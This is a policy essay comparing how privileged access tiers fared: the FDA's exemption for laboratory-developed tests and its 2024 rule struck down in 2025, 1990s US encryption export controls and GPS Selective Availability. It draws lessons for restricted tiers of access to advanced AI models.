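Hospital laboratories also said that they learned quickly about bad results. One director reported getting 3 to 10 questions a week from doctors. Other commenters replied that academic laboratories had the same problems as other laboratories. Kit makers argued that the exemption discouraged innovation, because a manufacturer has less reason to spend millions developing a test that passes review if a laboratory can offer a similar one without review.

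### The rule of 2024

In June 2023, a House committee urged the FDA to finish its own guidance or rules. In *US House committee recommends FDA move on rulemaking for LDT regulation*, McCarty (2023) called this a clear departure from Congress's earlier stance. The FDA proposed a rule that October, received more than 6,500 comments, and published the final version on May 6, 2024.

The rule would have ended the general exemption over four years. Laboratories would have started reporting faults after one year and registering their tests after two. Reviews would have come last, starting with the riskiest tests. The FDA estimated annual benefits of $3.5 billion and annual costs of $1.3 billion, but its highest cost estimate was more than three times its lowest benefit estimate.

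The final rule added several exemptions to the proposal. Tests already on the market would be exempt from review and most manufacturing standards unless laboratories changed them significantly. Tests that New York had approved would need no federal review. A hospital system's laboratory could skip review if it made a test for the system's own patients and no approved test met their needs. The Defense Department asked the FDA to keep exempting its tests, citing "operational readiness", and the FDA agreed to exempt both military and veterans' laboratories.

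The exemption for existing tests would have given laboratories an incentive to keep old tests, just as the owners of old power plants had an incentive to keep their plants. But laboratories would still have had to register the tests and report faults, so officials would have known how well the tests worked when they next reconsidered the exemption.

### The court ruling

ACLA and AMP sued in a federal court in Texas. Public Citizen, the American Cancer Society's advocacy arm and several other patient and medical groups filed a brief supporting the FDA. Professional groups including ASCP and the American Society for Microbiology supported the laboratories in a brief published by ADLM, another professional society.

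On March 31, 2025, Judge Sean Jordan struck down the whole rule. He held that the law's definition of a device clearly meant a tangible product, so the FDA had no authority over laboratory-developed tests. ASCP celebrated a "huge advocacy victory" in *Federal Judge Vacates FDA’s LDT Rule* (2025). The FDA, by then under a new administration, did not appeal, according to MedTech Dive. In September it restored the old wording of its regulations through *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025). Congress could still give the FDA this authority, and in July 2026 Arnold & Porter assessed new legislative proposals in *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* (2026).

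### Who deserves the credit

| Event | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| The FDA drops its draft guidance, 2017 | Pressure from laboratories and Congress, perhaps helped by the change of president |
| Congress leaves out the VALID Act, 2022 | Lobbying by academic centres and professional societies |
| The FDA adds exemptions to its rule, 2024 | Comments from laboratories, hospitals and the Defense Department |
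| The court strikes down the rule, 2025 | The wording of the device law |
| The FDA does not appeal, 2025 | Unclear: a weak case, a new administration or both |

The four tests for crediting access holders with a blocked rule give a mixed result. Positions before and after the exemption cannot be compared, because the exemption is older than most of the laboratory tests it covers. Comparing laboratories with kit makers is much more useful. The FDA pointed out that many of their tests use the same materials and technology for the same purposes, yet most of the organised laboratories fought the FDA's authority while kit makers wanted to extend it. Each side's position matched its commercial interest. However, the exemption did not determine every group's position, since the College of American Pathologists supported the VALID Act and ACLA was willing to bargain.

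It is also fairly clear that the opponents were resisting oversight, since the VALID Act would have let laboratories go on developing tests. But they did not reject all oversight. AMP wanted to update the CMS system, and ACLA objected mainly to regulation under a law written for devices. ACLA's willingness to negotiate over the VALID Act is consistent with its later lawsuit, because the bill would have created the separate legal framework it wanted.

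The defeat of the VALID Act is the best evidence that the exempted parties changed an outcome. Bucshon had a reason to blame outsiders for the bill's failure, and ASCP had a reason to impress its members, so neither is a neutral source. But their accounts agree with each other and with reporting from the time. Axios (2022) wrote that the bill's backers had been unable to win over academic medical centres. The bill had bipartisan support and was included in a major Senate bill, so it was not obviously going to fail. Still, a few congressional leaders decide what goes into a year-end spending law, and the lobbyists needed to persuade only some of them.

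The 2024 exemptions are even easier to trace, because the FDA explained them. The agency had proposed no special policy for hospitals with unmet needs, but it adopted one after receiving comments from hospital laboratory directors, which it quoted at length. Peltzman's model predicts this kind of compromise.

The court decided the case on the law, so although the laboratories' associations paid for it, a single laboratory with a good lawyer could have made the same argument and won. Lobbying had an indirect effect. The FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, had said in 2022 that he would rather have a clear law than act alone, but the laboratories helped to stop the VALID Act, which left the FDA with only its disputed authority under the 1976 law. The agency's long restraint also hurt it. If it had tried to regulate a few laboratories in the late 1970s, a court might have ruled against it then,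 and Congress could have amended the law before thousands of laboratories had a reason to object.

### Scattered users as defenders of AI access

Illumina, a maker of prenatal screening tests, spent more than $3 million over two quarters of 2022 on lobbying that included the VALID Act. That was over six times what the AAMC and AMP reported for the whole year, yet Bucshon gave the credit to university laboratories. The comparison is rough because lobbying totals cover many subjects. Still, doctors who say a rule will hurt their patients are more persuasive than a company protecting its revenue, and they live in every congressional district. If a rule on AI threatened hospitals' or university biologists' access to a model, they could probably defend that access better than Anthropic or OpenAI could. The security experts who signed the June open letter had some of the same credibility.

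Most AI access holders are in a weaker position than the laboratories were. The laboratories made their own tests, so no supplier could punish them for lobbying, and they had decades to build on the exemption. There are also far fewer trusted partners than the 12,000 laboratories, and few of the partners would lose a core part of their work.

The White House framework's exemption for open-weight models may be a closer match. It covers anyone who builds on such a model, without their having to apply or get a supplier's approval. Universities, startups and hospitals could spend years developing tools on these models, and would have respectable reasons to object if officials later wanted to review them. Because the framework is voluntary, the exemption is not strictly enforcement discretion. Making reviews compulsory later would need a legal basis that may be as doubtful as the FDA's. To keep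 the option of ending the exemption, officials could ask for reports of serious incidents involving open models now, while few organisations have much to lose by providing them.

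## Encryption exports and degraded GPS in the 1990s

American laboratories have kept their exemption for half a century, but the US government ended two other tiers of access in 2000. In January, it let companies export strong encryption to almost any private customer, which it had previously allowed only for banks and a few other favoured groups. In May, it stopped degrading the civilian signal of the Global Positioning System (GPS), whose full accuracy it had reserved for the military and other authorised users. These tiers resemble access to Mythos more closely than the laboratories' exemption does, because they gave some users a better version of a technology than others could get.

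### Why the length of a key matters

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, and an attacker can try every possible key. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as long to find as a 40-bit key.

The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* gives times for breaking keys of different lengths. In January 1997, breaking a 40-bit key took 3.5 hours. At that speed, a 56-bit key would have taken about 26 years. But before the end of the decade, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, broke a 56-bit key in 22 hours and 15 minutes with the help of nearly 100,000 PCs. The same machines could have broken a 40-bit key in about a second, but would have needed about 12 billion billion years to break a 128-bit key.

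By the late 1990s, a 40-bit key gave almost no protection, a 56-bit key kept out an ordinary thief but not a determined government, and nobody could hope to break a 128-bit key by trying every possibility. Any fixed limit on key length also allowed less protection as computers improved. If computers double in speed every 18 months, a key needs one more bit in that time to stay equally hard to break.

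American law limited the strength of the encryption that companies could export, but not what people could use within the United States. Few software companies wanted to make a separate, weaker version for foreigners, so much of the software they sold in the United States had weaker encryption too.

### How the export tiers worked

In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device with spare keys that two federal agencies would hold so that police with legal authority could decode a suspect's calls. Industry objected strongly to the government holding the keys, so the administration moved to a looser version called key recovery. A private company, or in some cases the user's own organisation, could hold the spare key and would have to hand it over on a lawful request.

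The administration used export permission to reward companies that cooperated. The main tiers in the table come from the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* and its companion report.

| Period | Exports allowed | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | Ordinary software with keys of up to 40 bits | Quick approval |
| From the end of 1996 | Keys of up to 56 bits | A promise to build in key recovery within two years |
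| From May 1997 | Keys of any length for banks | A single review, and use only for financial transactions |
| From late 1998 | Keys of any length for insurers, health organisations, online merchants and foreign subsidiaries of US companies | A single review, with limits on some uses |
| From January 2000 | Keys of any length for almost all private customers | A single review, then reports on many exports |

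Under the 1996 terms, a licence to export 56-bit products lasted six months, and officials renewed it only if the company showed progress on key recovery. A company that had already built in key recovery could export keys of any length. In 1998, the government stopped requiring companies to promise key recovery before exporting 56-bit products. Throughout, it kept stricter rules for seven countries that it accused of supporting terrorism.

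Banks got better terms than almost anyone else. Louis Freeh, the FBI director, described their exemption as a reward for a history of cooperation with law enforcement, according to FindLaw's *Piecing Together the Encryption Puzzle*. If access creates political loyalty, it should have done so among banks.

### Whether the favoured companies left the campaign

Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and the encryption firm RSA, founded the Key Recovery Alliance in October 1996. In their *Joint Press Announcement*, they said they would develop key-recovery products that could allow governments to ease export rules. The alliance grew to more than 50 members, and the Vice President's office spoke of a "critical mass" of companies willing to work with the government.

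Some of these companies continued to fight the policy. Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control* recounts that soon after 1991, RSA's chief executive, Jim Bidzos, spent a day with Bill Gates of Microsoft planning how to overturn the encryption rules. RSA then helped to found the alliance. Bidzos evidently still opposed the policy eleven months later, when he wrote in the New York Times that key recovery was like "giving the government the keys to all of our personal and professional lives". He later recalled that some members of the alliance wanted to help the government, while others just did not want to rebuff it.

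Another member, Network Associates, left in December 1997 because activists thought the alliance tainted its privacy software, PGP. Three months later, the company announced that a Swiss firm had written a version of PGP from a published book, which American law allowed anyone to export. The Swiss version had 128-bit keys and no key recovery. By November 1998, Network Associates had quietly rejoined the alliance after buying a company that belonged to it. Wired News' *NAI Back in Key Recovery Group* (1998) quotes Alan Davidson, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, who thought some members firmly opposed the government's policy but were in the alliance "because they feel they need to be".

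Membership was therefore a poor guide to a company's views, but it still helped the administration, because politicians often cited the alliance as proof that industry supported the policy. Access holders who lend their names to an AI program could similarly be cited as evidence of support for it, even if their own views had not changed.

The main coalition on the other side, Americans for Computer Privacy, began in March 1998 with more than 100 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, America Online, the National Rifle Association and some members of the Key Recovery Alliance. It lobbied for strong encryption and against export controls and compulsory key recovery. That July it launched a television and print advertising campaign, which the Senate majority leader praised on the Senate floor (Lott (1998), in *MEDIA CAMPAIGN HELPS INFORM CONGRESSIONAL ACTION ON ENCRYPTION*).

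In October 1998, the coalition still counted financial services among its members and described the issue as "far from resolved" in a notice for a press event (Americans for Computer Privacy (1998)). The coalition had launched ten months after the bank exemption, so at least part of the financial industry joined the campaign, or stayed in it, when banks already had much of what they needed. But the notice doesn't name any banks. The financial members could have been insurers, who did not get similar treatment until late 1998, and an exempt bank could have stayed on the list while doing less of the campaign's work. There is good evidence that cooperating technology companies stayed in the campaign, but little evidence that banks did.

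### Why partial exemptions did not end the campaign

A gatekeeper can sometimes protect a tier by admitting the tier's strongest opponents. The administration mostly admitted customers, but the strongest opponents were the companies that sold to them. If banks made up a tenth of a software maker's foreign sales, the bank exemption left the other nine tenths restricted. Admitting the company itself to the tier would not have solved this, because it needed permission to sell to everybody.

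Those who were exempt also had little reason to keep others out. A bank gains nothing when a retailer has weak encryption, and it may lose business if shoppers are afraid to enter their card numbers. Early access to Mythos is different because a bank that can find its own flaws first may gain an edge over a bank without access.

The campaign divided only after the broad liberalisation of January 2000. In 1998, three civil-liberties groups, including the EFF, had welcomed Americans for Computer Privacy as an ally in seeking "a complete and unrestricted repeal" of the controls (EFF (1998)). Two years later, the computer industry was satisfied with the new rules, but the same three groups complained that the rules were still too cumbersome for individuals. They also wanted Congress to write the change into law, since a later administration could reverse it. In this alliance, which resembles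 those Yandle described, the companies with a commercial interest lost their enthusiasm once they could sell what they wanted.

### Who deserves the credit for the change

Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people involved in the dispute, from NSA officials to privacy campaigners, and concluded that industry's argument about foreign markets was decisive. Companies said that foreigners would not buy products if the US government could get the keys. Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Only one interviewee, a former technical director at the NSA, thought industry had little influence.

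The interviewees were recalling events from more than 20 years earlier, and some had worked for the winning side. They were also explaining why the administration gave up on key recovery, which Jarvis and Martin date to about 1997, not why it liberalised nearly all exports in 2000. But officials who had lost the argument had no obvious reason to flatter industry, so their agreement with it is persuasive.

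It is less clear whether industry's argument was correct. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, recalled that "nobody looked too closely" at it, and suggested that a Turkish customer's spare key could have been kept in Turkey, under the authority of Turkish courts. The Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, estimated in 1998 that the policy would cost the US economy $35 billion to $96 billion by 2002, a wide range that suggests the cost was very uncertain.

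In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted more than 800 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which offered strong encryption. The government replied that few people used these products and that some were weaker than advertised. That was a fair objection to the count, but foreign products were improving, so customers had less reason each year to accept American limits. William Reinsch, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department, said that if foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, officials would rather they bought an American product than one Washington knew nothing about.

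The administration faced other pressures too. In 1997, the European Commission rejected key recovery and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse it, leaving little hope of a common international system. In May 1999, a federal appeals court ruled that encryption source code was protected speech. A majority of the House, 257 members, co-sponsored a bill to loosen the controls, but five committees produced conflicting versions, two of which strengthened the president's power over exports. Congress never passed a law, but officials had good reason to act before a court or Congress decided the policy for them.

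### How the government degraded GPS

Under a policy called Selective Availability, the Pentagon added errors to the public GPS signal. Military receivers had codes that let them remove the errors.

A study by RAND, an American research organisation, lists the typical errors in each measured distance. Selective Availability contributed 24 metres, the upper atmosphere 7, and four other sources between 0.7 and 3.6 metres each. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

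√(24.0² + 7.0² + 3.6² + 1.5² + 1.2² + 0.7²) ≈ 25.3 metres

The typical arrangement of the satellites doubles this figure, and covering about 95% of readings doubles it again, giving civilian receivers a margin of error of about 101 metres. Without Selective Availability, the initial figure is 8.1 metres and the margin is about 32 metres. Military receivers, which could also correct for most of the atmospheric error, had a margin of about 16 metres.

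The Pentagon began degrading the civilian GPS signal in March 1990, stopped for the Gulf War and resumed in July 1991, according to the government's *GPS SA Event QAs*. American forces did not have enough military receivers, so some of the soldiers the tier was meant to favour needed the civilian signal.

### How civilians got around it

Engineers soon found a way to remove the errors. They put a receiver at a precisely known location and compared its true distance from each satellite with the distance the signal implied. They broadcast the difference, and nearby receivers subtracted it from their own measurements. This technique, called differential GPS, also removed much of the atmospheric error, so it could give civilians better accuracy than the military's own signal.

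The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) reported that commercial and government services already routinely gave positions accurate to about one metre in the United States and most of the world's populated areas. The council expected that any enemy able to build GPS-guided weapons could also set up a correction station, which took less than an hour to install. Some Pentagon officials replied that enemies were more likely to use the uncorrected signal because it took less skill, and that American forces could jam or destroy the stations. The council doubted that the forces would find every station, and recommended jamming all navigation signals in a war zone instead.

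While the Pentagon was deliberately degrading the GPS signal, other parts of the federal government were paying to correct it. The Coast Guard was building a $15 million correction system for ships, and the Federal Aviation Administration was planning a nationwide one for aircraft. By 2000, the Transportation Department was spending $100 million to $120 million a year on such systems. Not all of this money went toward undoing Selective Availability, because landing an aircraft in fog requires better accuracy than even an undegraded signal provides.

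*The Commercialization of the Global Positioning System* (McLaughlin, 1997) reports that civilian users also outnumbered military ones by ten to one in 1995. Congress sided with them in a defence bill that would ban Selective Availability after May 1, 1996 unless the Pentagon submitted a plan that included other ways to deny GPS to hostile forces (U.S. Congress, *Defense Authorization Conference Report*). In March 1996, President Clinton promised to end the degradation within ten years and ordered yearly reviews, starting in 2000, of whether the military still needed it. The military would therefore have to keep justifying its privileged access, as the privileged party did in the methyl bromide case.

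### The end of Selective Availability

The Pentagon completed its first review early and recommended that the government stop degrading GPS. Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defence, told reporters that the military had waited only until it could block GPS in a limited area, such as a war zone, without disturbing users elsewhere (White House's *Press Briefing* (2000)). The military finished the last convincing test shortly before February 2000.

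Clinton's advisers gave a further reason in a secret memo of April 28, 2000, since released by the Clinton Presidential Library (2026). They wrote, "We hope to discourage Galileo's development," referring to the satellite system that Europeans were then considering and later built. Three days later, an official told reporters that foreign systems were "not really a driver" of the decision. The memo is better evidence of what the White House wanted than the official's statement, but it also quotes Defense Secretary William Cohen's judgement that Selective Availability had "minimal military utility", so Galileo probably affected the timing more than the decision itself.

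The change took effect that night and improved civilian accuracy to between 10 and 20 metres. Clinton ordered the Pentagon to keep the ability to restart the degradation, which industry groups opposed because makers of aviation equipment would still have to design for degraded signals (Aviation Today's *the real reason selective availability was turned off* (2000)). In 2007, the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without that ability.

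### The businesses that gained from a worse signal

About a dozen companies made their money correcting the degraded signal, according to Washington Technology's *Another Clash Over Territory In Outer Space* (1994). Under Olson's theory, a group this small should organise easily, and the companies did complain in 1994. But they objected to the government's plan to offer its own corrections, which threatened to undercut them. Ronald Haley, who ran one of the companies, warned that it would be "a real problem" if the government gave the service away.

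RAND found that makers of GPS equipment were also ambivalent about ending Selective Availability. They mentioned national security, but also the slight advantage that the degradation gave companies selling corrections for it. One consultancy forecast that the North American market from 1994 to 2004 would be worth $64 billion without the degradation and $42 billion with it. The manufacturers seem to have doubted this, because they thought low prices mattered more to buyers than accuracy.

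In May 2000, Clinton's science adviser knew of no opposition, at home or abroad, to ending the degradation of GPS signals. Companies that sold GPS corrections could still keep the customers who needed accuracy of a metre or less. They were also badly placed to defend a policy meant to deny enemies accurate positions, because they had helped undermine it by selling accurate positions to anyone who paid.

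The Coast Guard also stood to lose funding for its correction network. It asked for $18.7 million to extend the network across the country, but less than three weeks after the announcement, a House committee gave it nothing (Nextgov's *GPS augmentation funding mixed* (2000)). Experts had predicted that the announcement would lead politicians to consider the network unnecessary, but Congress had already halved the Coast Guard's request the year before.

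### What the two collapses had in common

In both cases, the outsiders were numerous, already organised and united behind a single demand. Software makers wanted to sell strong encryption to everyone, and civilian GPS users all wanted the more accurate signal. Admitting a few more organisations to the privileged tier would not have satisfied either group. By contrast, the organisations left out of Glasswing mostly wanted access for themselves, so a developer can satisfy them one at a time.

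Outsiders also had substitutes. Foreign encryption was good enough to threaten American sales, and differential GPS was more accurate than the military signal. Open-weight models could be a similar substitute for restricted AI tiers if they caught up with the best closed models.

The privileges lost value each year. Faster computers made permission to export 56-bit keys less useful, and each new correction station reduced the military's lead in GPS accuracy. Nobody restored that value, whereas an AI developer can restore the value of early access every few months by releasing a new model to its partners first. This may be the most important reason to expect AI tiers to last longer.

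Officials also gave up the tiers more easily because they had other ways to pursue the same goals. The Pentagon could jam GPS locally. The administration proposed $80 million over four years for an FBI centre that would help investigators deal with encryption, though Congress never took up the bill. A government whose only protection against AI-assisted hacking is restricted access will probably defend that restriction longer.

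These conditions are plausible explanations, but two cases in which tiers fell cannot show how often tiers survive under the same conditions.

### When the fall of a tier weakens oversight

Ending Selective Availability did not weaken oversight, because the policy did not check anyone's conduct. Under the encryption rules, officials reviewed products, set conditions and could refuse a licence, so the companies and campaigners who ended those tiers defeated a government control. They also helped to stop a stricter control, mandatory key recovery. In September 1997, Freeh asked Congress to require it in encryption products made or sold in the United States, and a House committee approved a similar proposal, but it never became law.

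The public may well have been better off as a result. A group of cryptographers and computer scientists had concluded that key recovery would give thieves a new way to get at people's data and make systems more expensive and less secure. The National Research Council had also recommended in 1996 that the government gradually relax its export controls. But police lost a power they had wanted to use with court orders, and Baker still believes criminals and terrorists have benefited.

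The government kept trying to read encrypted messages. Documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a secret program to weaken commercial encryption products and influence international standards. Jarvis and Martin think the NSA may have invested more in such methods because it had lost the public argument in the 1990s. If so, the government replaced a published policy with a secret one, and companies could no longer challenge the policy in court.

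AI tiers involve a similar trade-off, because some checks on users, such as identity verification, exist only within the tier. The Pentagon avoided such a trade-off with GPS by testing a narrower control before it gave up the broad one.
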